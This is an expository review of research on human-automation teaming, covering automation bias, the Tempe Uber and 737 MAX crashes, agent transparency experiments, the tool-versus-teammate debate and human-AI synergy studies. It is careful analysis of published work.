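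Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and miss the automation's faults because they are attending to manual tasks. In automation bias, a person may look at the relevant instrument but give it too little thought because the machine has already supplied an answer.

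Both problems can arise with either role:

| | Tool role | Worker role |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator stops checking one drone while instructing another | The pilot stops checking for forgotten tasks because the associate usually finds them |
| Omission error | The operator misses a soldier that the drone failed to mark | The pilot misses a task that the associate failed to recognise |
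| Commission error | The operator accepts a wrong label | The commander accepts a wrong proposal |

The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Adding a second person is not a reliable fix either, because automation bias also affects teams. A designer who relies on the operator to catch the machine's mistakes therefore needs evidence that operators will catch them under a realistic workload.

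A missed fault does not prove that someone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers must first establish how often the person should have checked. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a missed fault causes an hour of extra work. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a fault exceeds 10/3,600, or one in 360. An operator who checks a very reliable machine less often may be using their time well, even if they occasionally miss a fault.

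That defence is much weaker when a missed fault can kill someone within seconds. A person then has to watch the machine almost continuously, and people do this poorly when the machine rarely fails.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and foot near the controls, and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes before the crash.

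| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down toward her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
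| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

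Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash within the limits Uber had set. In Tempe, hard braking within those limits could not prevent the crash, so the system was designed to slow the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

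The operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. On the same stretch earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

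Streaming a video is a deliberate distraction, so the crash is weak evidence about operators who try to pay attention. It is stronger evidence against Uber's design, which removed several automatic protections and made the operator the main safeguard. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when even an attentive operator could have done almost nothing.

The car was closer to a tool than to a worker, because it carried out a fixed task while a person supervised. The operator switched it on along a route the company had already mapped. She did not give it goals or constraints or decide how much authority it had, so it was not a delegated agent in the full sense. Unlike the operator of a drone that can be safely neglected for six minutes, she could not safely look away, even though she had almost nothing to do.

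### The 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX resembled a worker in that it started actions without an order. Boeing added it because the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If a sensor measured too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS adjusted the tail to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still too steep.

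The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two fatal accidents in which a faulty sensor reading caused an automated system to push the plane's nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor showed an angle of attack about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The system pushed the nose down twice, paused while the flaps were out, then pushed it down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected, and all 189 people aboard died.

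In March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 disagreed by about 59 degrees. The crew discussed the cutoff switches for the electric trim, the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief adjustments, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down again, and the aircraft went into a dive that killed all 157 people aboard.

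Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted tail movement and follow the procedure for it. It tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the accidents, that sensor also caused false stall warnings, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had a much clearer problem to diagnose than the accident crews did.

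The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A different crew noticed the repeated nose-down movements, cut off the electric trim, and completed the flight by adjusting the tail manually. Surviving the fault depended on the crew working out what the aircraft was doing while several alerts indicated other problems.

The NTSB used preliminary accident reports. The later Indonesian investigation report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), concluded that MCAS, which Boeing had not disclosed to the crew, got its data only from the faulty sensor. The investigators identified nine contributing factors, including faulty maintenance and the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts and repeated activations. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the chief investigator as saying that the accident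 might not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

MCAS was not an associate system, because it had no mission order or model of the crew's tasks and responded only to a sensor threshold and a few other conditions. An associate that followed the Munich rules would first have checked whether the crew was dealing with the problem, preferred a warning to a takeover, and announced anything it did. The crashes show the danger of letting a machine repeat an action on bad data when the crew does not know why the machine is acting, but they cannot show how often a real associate would fail.

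### What counts as an automation failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that narrow definitions of failure, such as the sudden breakdowns in most laboratory experiments, leave out much of what goes wrong in real work. They examined three aviation incidents and proposed a taxonomy, which they later revised after other researchers commented on it:

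| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function because of a fault in its power, hardware or programming | An autopilot loses power |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation follows its design, but with bad data or in conditions the designers did not plan for | MCAS acts on a faulty sensor |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | People cannot tell what the automation is doing, or it has too much or too little authority | The Tempe car suppresses braking without an alert |
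| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misunderstand the automation, or an organisation trains or equips them badly | A crew flies on without having switched on the autopilot |

A systemic failure can be hard to trace because the automation may be working as designed. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke therefore treats people, automation and other equipment as one system and asks how the whole system responds. The idea applies to both roles. A drone with a wrong position estimate can work as designed and still scout the wrong place, and an associate with a blocked camera can remind a pilot of a task the pilot is already doing.

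Critics found the taxonomy's categories hard to tell apart. A hidden operating mode, for example, could be a systemic failure or an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they sort failures by what happens inside the system, so failures from two categories can look alike to the operator. Endsley also objected that the taxonomy does not connect causes to their effects on people. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that it was never meant to.

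van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed four classes instead: basic failures, failures induced by the design, failures of coordination, and systemic failures. They also pointed out that operators care mainly about whether the automation still does its job. A pilot who has lost the autopilot's help gains little from hearing that every component met its specification.

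The taxonomy is most useful for finding gaps in the evidence. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez used it to sort the failures in experiments on automated driving and found only two studies with a systemic failure. Systemic failures, the kind that started both 737 MAX accidents, therefore have the least experimental evidence.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, considers what the crew can see more important than whether an event is classified as an automation failure. On this view, human factors specialists should make sure the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but leads to an unsafe situation.

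### Does more explanation help?

Transparency means showing people what an agent is doing and why. In a NASA talk, Wickens presented it as a possible "free lunch", because it might support situation awareness and make failures easier to handle without losing the benefits of automation.

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues published in 2014, sets out what an agent could show. It has three levels, which match Endsley's three steps of perceiving, understanding and anticipating. For a scouting drone, they might look like this:

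| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, plans and current actions | The drone is taking the northern route to point B |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Low cloud blocks the southern route |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | It should arrive in four minutes, with a 70% chance of a clear picture |

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on how information about an agent's reasoning affects complacency. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. Each participant saw one of three levels of explanation: the suggestion alone, the suggestion with a reason, or the suggestion with a reason and the age of the report it was based on.

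The main sign of complacency was accepting a wrong suggestion. The researchers also counted how often people rejected a correct one, because a person who refuses everything never makes the first mistake but gets little benefit from the agent. An example with invented numbers shows why both counts are needed. Suppose an agent makes 20 suggestions, of which 15 are right:

| Explanation | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions |
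|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 |
| One that people can check | 14 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 18 of 20 |
| One that is persuasive but hard to check | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 20 |

People follow the agent most, and perhaps trust it most, when it gives the persuasive explanation, but they also make the worst decisions. A designer who measured only whether people liked or followed the agent would choose this explanation.

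In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency, but adding more information, such as the age of a report, increased it again. Performance also suffered, and participants' trust matched the agent's actual reliability less closely. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A participant who learns that a report is several hours old has to decide whether it still matters, and may find it easier to let the agent decide.

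In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and individual differences influenced the results more. One likely explanation is that people who could compare the routes themselves had less need of the agent's reasons. The extra information also seemed to reduce the harm from the ambiguous explanation.

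The two experiments suggest that a reason helps most when people lack other information and can tell what the reason implies. They do not support a rule that more transparency is better. The agent made proposals that people could accept or reject, so the results apply more directly to planning help than to an associate that has already taken over a task.

There is also some evidence from the worker role. The Munich group made its helicopter associate communicate what it was doing in a more human way and tested the change in a simulator. The pilots' situation awareness improved, as the designers wanted, but they also perceived the associate as more intelligent. That could be a drawback if it makes pilots less willing to question the associate, and measures of awareness alone would not reveal such reluctance.

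Explanations also take time and attention, which were scarce in both accidents. In Tempe, an alert at the start of the braking delay would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than the NTSB estimated an attentive driver needed. The system's changing classifications were an earlier sign of uncertainty, and a warning based on them could have given the operator several seconds. But alerts for every object the car had trouble classifying might include so many false alarms that operators would learn to ignore them.

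The 737 MAX crews already had more alerts than they could easily interpret. Another message would have helped only if it directed them to the cause or the correct response. The NTSB therefore called for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and rank them by priority.

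## Does it help to treat the agent as a teammate?

Explanations are one part of a broader proposal to make the agent a teammate. Researchers disagree whether this is a good idea, partly because "teammate" can refer to three separate decisions. Designers decide how to divide the work, for example whether a person assigns every task or the agent is always responsible for part of the job. They also decide how the agent behaves, such as whether it announces its plans and adapts to its partner's. The organisation decides how to describe the agent to people, and it can start calling its scheduling software a "digital colleague" without changing the software.

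An agent in the worker role shares the work objective and acts on its own initiative, so it partly fits the usual idea of a teammate. But "teammate" often also implies conversation, trust or loyalty, and an agent can share an objective without any of these.

### Dividing the job by role

A 2019 doctoral project at Wright State University compared two ways of dividing the same job. Each of 24 participants sat at a control station for several simulated uncrewed vehicles and defended a base with a partner. Some had a human partner and others an automated one. In the operator-driven structure, the participant supervised the partner's work. In the role-driven structure, each had a role and handled the tasks that belonged to it. Every participant completed four 30-minute trials, which covered both structures and two levels of mission complexity.

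Teams performed better on every measure with the role-driven structure, and workload was lower. This is unusual, because designs that reduce an operator's workload often reduce performance too. Both probably improved because the operator no longer had to hand out tasks. A standing role reduces the interaction time in the fan-out formula, since one agreement at the start replaces many separate orders.

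People with a human partner communicated more and rated the partner as more trustworthy and reliable, but team performance did not differ between human and automated partners. This comparison is less sensitive than the comparison of structures, in which each person tried both. Each participant had only one kind of partner, so if the split was even, there were only 12 people in each group, and a modest difference in performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

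The result supports giving an agent its own part of the job, but most people mean more than that by a teammate. An automated partner that handles every vehicle alarm on the northern side of a base could still be a tool with one very broad order. It might not know why the base matters or notice that the operator is struggling. The experiment also used a job that people can split fairly cleanly, and separate roles would presumably help less where each task depends on the one before it.

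### Changing the label

What people hear about an agent seems to matter less, at least on paper. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, a study in the journal *Research for People in Organizations*, asked people to imagine a working day in recruiting or science with the help of an AI system. One version of the story presented the AI as a tool and the other as a teammate. About 150 people read one of the two and then rated the AI on three scales:

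| Scale | After the tool story | After the teammate story |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a teammate (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.68 |
| AI as a tool (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| From tool (1) to teammate (100) | 27.7 | 30.6 |

None of these differences was significant. The estimated effect was 3.3 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 4.1, so the data are consistent with a shift of up to about 11 points but not with a large one. The teammate story both called the AI a teammate and described it as acting proactively, yet most people still thought of it as a tool.

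Participants read a story about the agent but did not work with it, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on their existing beliefs about AI. Working with a real system for a month might change their views.

The study did find that people who saw the AI as more of a teammate also reported more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together and wanting to work toward the same goals. The correlation was .80, high enough that the two questionnaires may be measuring much the same thing. One measured whether the person and the AI form a social unit, and the other whether they have a good relationship. Unreliable questionnaires also lower the observed correlation. The usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (.83 and .92), which gives about .92. The result is therefore poor evidence that seeing the AI as a teammate produces cohesion,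 and the study did not measure how well anyone worked.

Presentation can have stronger effects when it is part of the machine itself. *Tools or Teammates?* (McCarthy, 2023) started an online discussion among human factors researchers, in which Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University pointed to research on self-driving cars. Giving a car a human name and voice can make people trust it more and think it more competent. Since the car drives no better, the extra trust is unearned and could make automation bias worse. Tulk Jesso also worries that adding humanlike agents to a team, even briefly, could create opportunities for people to treat their human teammates unfairly or rudely.

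### What a team player has to do

Calling an agent a teammate is easier than making it behave like one. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the best-known list of what that behaviour would require, based on how people work together. Joint activity depends on what the paper calls the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and repair misunderstandings. The parties must also be able to predict and direct one another, and they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions.

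People work constantly to maintain that common ground. During an army exercise that some of these researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called that person to make sure.

Here are the ten challenges, with examples that apply them to the Munich helicopter and its drones:

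| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | A drone reports that it can no longer do its part |
| Adequate models | The associate recognises that the commander is falling behind |
| Predictability | A drone responds to low cloud in the same way each time |
| Directability | The commander can change a drone's limits in flight |
| Showing status and intentions | A drone displays the route it is about to take |
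| Interpreting signals | The associate treats an unusual pause as a possible sign of trouble |
| Goal negotiation | The associate and the commander settle which task to drop when time runs short |
| Collaborative planning | The planner accepts changes to a half-finished plan |
| Attention management | The associate points out the one message that matters |
| Cost control | A drone does not report every waypoint |

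Several of these would improve a tool just as much as a teammate. Any operator wants a drone that is predictable and easy to redirect, shows its route, and gives warning when it fails. Modelling the partner, reading their signals and managing their attention require something closer to the worker role. The Munich rules do not allow full goal negotiation, because they exclude the work objective from negotiation.

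Some of the challenges also conflict with each other. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt in return. Warnings have a similar problem. Klein and colleagues point out that designers usually add an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a fixed threshold. The alarm tends to sound too early or too late, because whether a value is worrying depends on what else is happening.

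In 2004, Klein and colleagues did not think any existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. At best, they expected an agent to be a team member like a young child or a novice, who takes language literally and misses nuance. Agents now handle language much better, but fluency alone does not make an agent predictable or show that it will keep to an agreement.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour changes how people see it. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tokadlı and Dorneich in which people rated an AI system as more like a teammate when it gave cues about its actions within the work environment than when it worked separately on a screen. This result is more promising than the one for labels, though a higher rating does not mean that the work improved.

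### The case for teammates

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions*, defend the teammate idea by comparing an autopilot with an autonomous drone wingman. A pilot who readily trusts an autopilot with their life would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which the drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check. With the drone, the pilot has to wonder whether it will help when needed, whether it understands the threats in the same way, and whether the two can communicate well enough when the situation changes.

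People have long had to ask such questions about each other, and Lyons and colleagues argue that they answer them with social habits that evolved through foraging and fighting in groups. A machine that fits those habits could make joint work smoother, and its designers could draw on decades of research on human teams. That research finds that teams do better when members share an understanding of the task, the equipment and one another, and when they signal that they are pursuing the team's goals. Machines may even have one advantage over human teammates, since a person may be more willing to guess or report bad news in front of a machine, which does not judge people.

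One experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe does involve a machine. When people saw a planning program's reasons for recommending that a drone be rerouted, they complied twice as often, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the program. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the recommendations were right, since the RoboLeader experiments showed that people can also accept bad ones.

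The argument's weak point is its distinction between automation, which is a tool, and autonomy, which could be a teammate. Lyons and colleagues concede that the difference depends on how people perceive the machine. They also endorse a definition of autonomy as technology that can work with people as a teammate, which makes it circular to say that a machine can be a teammate because it is autonomous. The wingman example shows that people feel differently about the two machines, but not which design works better.

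Other defenders of the teammate idea make weaker claims. In the discussion that McCarthy started, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University proposed thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. A search dog and its handler share a goal, have different jobs and depend on each other, and nobody expects the dog to be human or to be in charge. Christopher Miller, who developed the Playbook interface, replied that a lever can fit much the same description. He still supports the idea because people regularly treat complex machines as social partners, whatever the designers intended.

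### The case for powerful tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who helped found the field of human-computer interaction, takes the opposite view. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know the user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that people understand and control, and he still argues for it in *Human-Centered AI*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He hopes for "supertools" and "active appliances" instead of teammates, partners and collaborators. His model is the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but lets people take the picture they want. For an older person who has trouble clearing the table, he would prefer a small dishwasher built into or beside the table to a robot that carries the plates away.

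Shneiderman prefers direct manipulation, in which the objects and possible actions are visible on a screen and the user chooses each action, such as dragging a file to the trash. The user can see what will happen, which Shneiderman considers essential because people, not machines, are responsible for the result.

He blames designs that put autonomy first for several fatal accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes. Those crashes support him only in part. MCAS did act without a command from the pilots, but Boeing had not told the Lion Air crew about it, and it repeatedly undid their corrections. That made it a bad tool, but it would also fail most of the tests that Klein and colleagues set for a team player.

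Direct manipulation also has limits. An operator with four drones cannot choose every action of each one, and a tool does nothing about a task its user has forgotten. Shneiderman accepts some machines that act unasked, since he wants carmakers to build on collision avoidance. He objects mainly to machine initiative that people cannot foresee or control.

### Interdependence

Michael Rayo of Ohio State University, who also took part in the discussion, sees risks in both words. "Teammate" can suggest that the machine is human, and "tool" obscures how any machine that interprets data for people also affects how they think. He prefers to design the joint activity and ask what each party contributes to it. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University would also drop the labels, and cares more about whether people know what the agent can do. He compares explaining this to introducing an uncle who has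 had a stroke and sometimes cannot find a word, because people are patient with him once they know.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues give the fullest version of this position in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argue that designers should first look at interdependence, or how each party's work depends on the other's, and use that to decide how independent the agent should be. They call this approach coactive design.

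#### The block-moving experiment

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when an agent becomes more independent and nothing else changes. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game in which a human and an agent had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each moved a figure of their own. They could not see each other, and they could see only the blocks in the room they were in. Every student played four versions:

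| Version | What the human told the agent to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Find a colour or deliver it, with the agent choosing where to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal, with the agent making all further decisions |

The agent never made a mistake, so overtrust in a faulty machine could not explain any problems. The agent reported when it had finished a task but gave no other information.

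As the agent became more independent, the students found it less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were statistically clear.

Coordination broke down in version 4. The human and the agent spent time carrying blocks of the same colour, which hardly happened in the other versions because the human chose the colour. The agent also got in the human's way at the doors far more often. The players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five in version 4 and three in version 1, where the students were busiest with commands. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose version 3 and 17% chose version 4. One student liked version 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control".

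The experiment shows that coordination suffered, but its evidence on speed is too weak to show that the team became slower. Average completion times improved and then got worse as autonomy rose, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = .20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the 24 students did not get their best time in version 4. If all four versions were equally fast, the expected figure would be 75%, and a figure of 83% or higher would come up by chance about a quarter of the time.

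The change from version 3 to version 4 also nearly changes the agent's role. In the first three versions, the agent was a tool that waited for tasks. In version 4, after a single command, it worked toward the same objective as the human, splitting the work into tasks and starting each one itself. It was now a fellow worker, but it never told the human which block it had gone to fetch, whereas two people working together would have called out the colour.

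Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out such messages and did not test a version that included them. They therefore showed how much the lack of coordination hurt the team, but not how much of that harm better communication would prevent. Fixed roles might also prevent much of it. If the human had handled red and blue blocks and the agent the rest, they could not have fetched the same colour. This may partly explain why the role-driven structure worked well in the base-defence study, where people with an automated partner communicated less than people with a human one and performed no worse.

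### Are people and AI better together?

Lyons and colleagues hope that people and machines together can outperform either alone, and they cite chess, where novices with a computer partner have beaten masters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) drew on much more evidence in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguished augmentation, in which the combination does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

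They measured both with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations showed clear augmentation (0.64) but no synergy, because they did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (−0.23).

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. Combinations beat both parties when the human was the stronger one (0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern:

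| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If human and AI errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and about 95% of the birds, and a person who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. The true ceilings are probably lower, since some items are hard for both. People came close on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when the AI is wrong.

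This is weaker evidence against treating the agent as a teammate than it may seem. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Usually both had worked on the whole problem, which is more like asking for a second opinion than dividing a job. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. Results were also better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing between options. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

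#### What has been found since

The loss has come back in the newer research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and combine experiments on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
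| Combination compared with the human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The new analysis draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 include the AI working alone, so the finding on synergy rests on far fewer results than the finding on augmentation. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Peer-reviewed studies also appear well after the models they test. As models improve, synergy may become harder to reach, because the team must outperform a better AI.

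Experiments with some division of labour between the human and the AI showed more augmentation (*p* = .005) and more synergy (*p* = .031), which is the most relevant new result for agent design. It agrees with the base-defence study, but it is a correlation across experiments that differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested several such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as an idea for future experiments. Explanations from the AI were also associated with more augmentation in the new results, although they had made no significant difference in 2024.

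*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more optimistic results. People improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI in a two-way exchange, and they gained even on problems that the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing when the AI was wrong. But the two datasets come from different settings, so the contrast cannot show that two-way exchange caused the gain. The paper's main measure of "synergy" is improvement over the human alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation, so its findings conflict less with theirs than the wording suggests. The paper also finds signs that people adapt to the AI but current models do not yet adapt to people, which would make the team one-sided by the standards of Klein and colleagues.

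People may also need time to learn when to rely on the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn this. That is plausible, since people failed to judge when to believe the AI with the hotel reviews.

### Who is responsible?

An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so people bear the responsibility whether they call the agent a tool or a teammate. The positions differ on which people bear it and what those people need in return.

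In Shneiderman's view, the user is responsible for what the tool does and so must be able to predict it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland HCIL page on his work, lists what he also expects from organisations: a safety culture among managers, independent oversight and government regulation.

Treating an agent as a teammate creates a gap in responsibility. A human wingman answers for their own flying, but a drone cannot, so its share of the responsibility has to pass to someone else. Cooke stresses that calling a machine a teammate does not put it in control, which suggests that responsibility stays with the people in control. They may feel it less strongly, though. Miller observes that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the robot when a robot does something harmful. An organisation that introduces an agent as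 a colleague therefore needs to state who answers for the agent's work.

If interdependence matters most, designers bear more of the responsibility. A student who fetched the same red block as the agent wasn't careless, because the game gave the student no way to find out what the agent was carrying. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it blamed Uber as well as the operator for the Tempe crash.

Shneiderman would install the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, which would be useful whether people treat the agent as a tool or a teammate. After a failure, investigators need to know whether the operator gave a bad order, the agent misjudged the situation, or the interface hid what either was doing from the other.

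## Can one system combine both designs?

Finding out who made a mistake is especially hard when a system has agents in both roles, as the Munich helicopter does with its scouting drones (tools) and its associate (a worker). Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich call the idea that agents can take either role "Dual Mode Cognitive Design" and first described it at length in a 2010 book.

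### Why delegation needs a second agent

Delegation lets one commander use three drones, but someone still has to choose where they go and review what they find. In war, the enemy may jam the radio link, so that person cannot rely on doing this from the safety of the ground. Heilemann and colleagues add that ethical guidelines demand a human decision-maker on the spot. The work therefore falls to a helicopter crew, who must also fly their own aircraft.

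In an ordinary two-seat transport helicopter, the commander plans the mission, handles much of the radio traffic and manages the aircraft's systems, while the other pilot flies and navigates. When drones are added, the commander has to follow events in several places at once and has less attention for the helicopter. The flying pilot takes on more responsibility for the helicopter, so delegation adds work for both pilots.

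The drones cannot make up for this, because none of them can do the associate's job of noticing that nobody has scouted the next leg or that the flying pilot has skipped a checklist.

The mission planner connects the two kinds of agent, since both the commander and the associate can use it to give the drones tasks. In the forgotten reconnaissance case, a drone left on an order that the commander had not given. That solved the immediate problem but weakened an advantage of the tool role, that operators know what they have told their machines to do. A combined system has to show the commander which orders came from the associate, or the commander may later be surprised by where a drone is.

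### The helicopter trials

The Munich group tested the combined system in its helicopter simulator. Seven military pilots in four crews flew five missions with three drones. The associate stepped in on 37 kinds of task, and the researchers went through 45 interventions in detail with the crews.

| Pilots' judgement of the intervention | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|
| They felt supported | 84% |
| It was useful | 87% |
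| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| They clearly understood which type of help it was | 78% |
| It came at an appropriate time | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| It put them under no time pressure | 87% |
| It took away too much work | 11% |
| It gave too little support | 14% |

The pilots mostly approved of the help, but their ratings were weaker for time and clarity. In a third of the cases, pilots did not have enough time to solve the problem. This is predictable, because an associate that waits to see whether the crew will cope leaves them less time if they don't. In about ten cases, they did not clearly understand whether the associate was reminding them, simplifying the task or taking it over. The pilot whose after-take-off checklist the associate completed gave it 6 out of 7 for support but 5 for the clarity of its strategy. The researchers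 suggest that the associate announce in advance how it will share the work.

They concluded that the associate is useful and its interventions beneficial. They also credited it with preventing the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment or changing the route shortly before an enemy would have detected the aircraft.

#### How far the results support that conclusion

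The main difficulty is that the researchers did not vary the system, so there are no missions without the associate to compare. Some of the errors it corrected may have happened only because the crew was busy with drones. A full test would need four versions of the same missions. With invented numbers for serious errors per mission, the results might look like this:

| | No associate | Associate |
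|---|---|---|
| No drones | 2 | 1 |
| Three drones | 5 | 3 |

In this example, the associate prevents two errors when the crew has drones, but the crew still makes more errors than a crew with neither drones nor an associate. The drones might be worth the extra errors because they find threats along the route. The Munich trial covered only the bottom right cell, so it can't show how much the associate helped or whether the combination was an improvement. A simpler remedy, such as a warning horn to remind the crew about the landing gear, might also have done some of what the associate did.

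Other researchers have made such comparisons. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate trial included missions without the associate, and FlightGlobal reports that 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet with and without an AI assistant.

The Munich ratings also cover only the times when the associate acted. If it failed to notice a forgotten task, there was no intervention to rate, so it could have missed many such tasks and still received a high approval rate.

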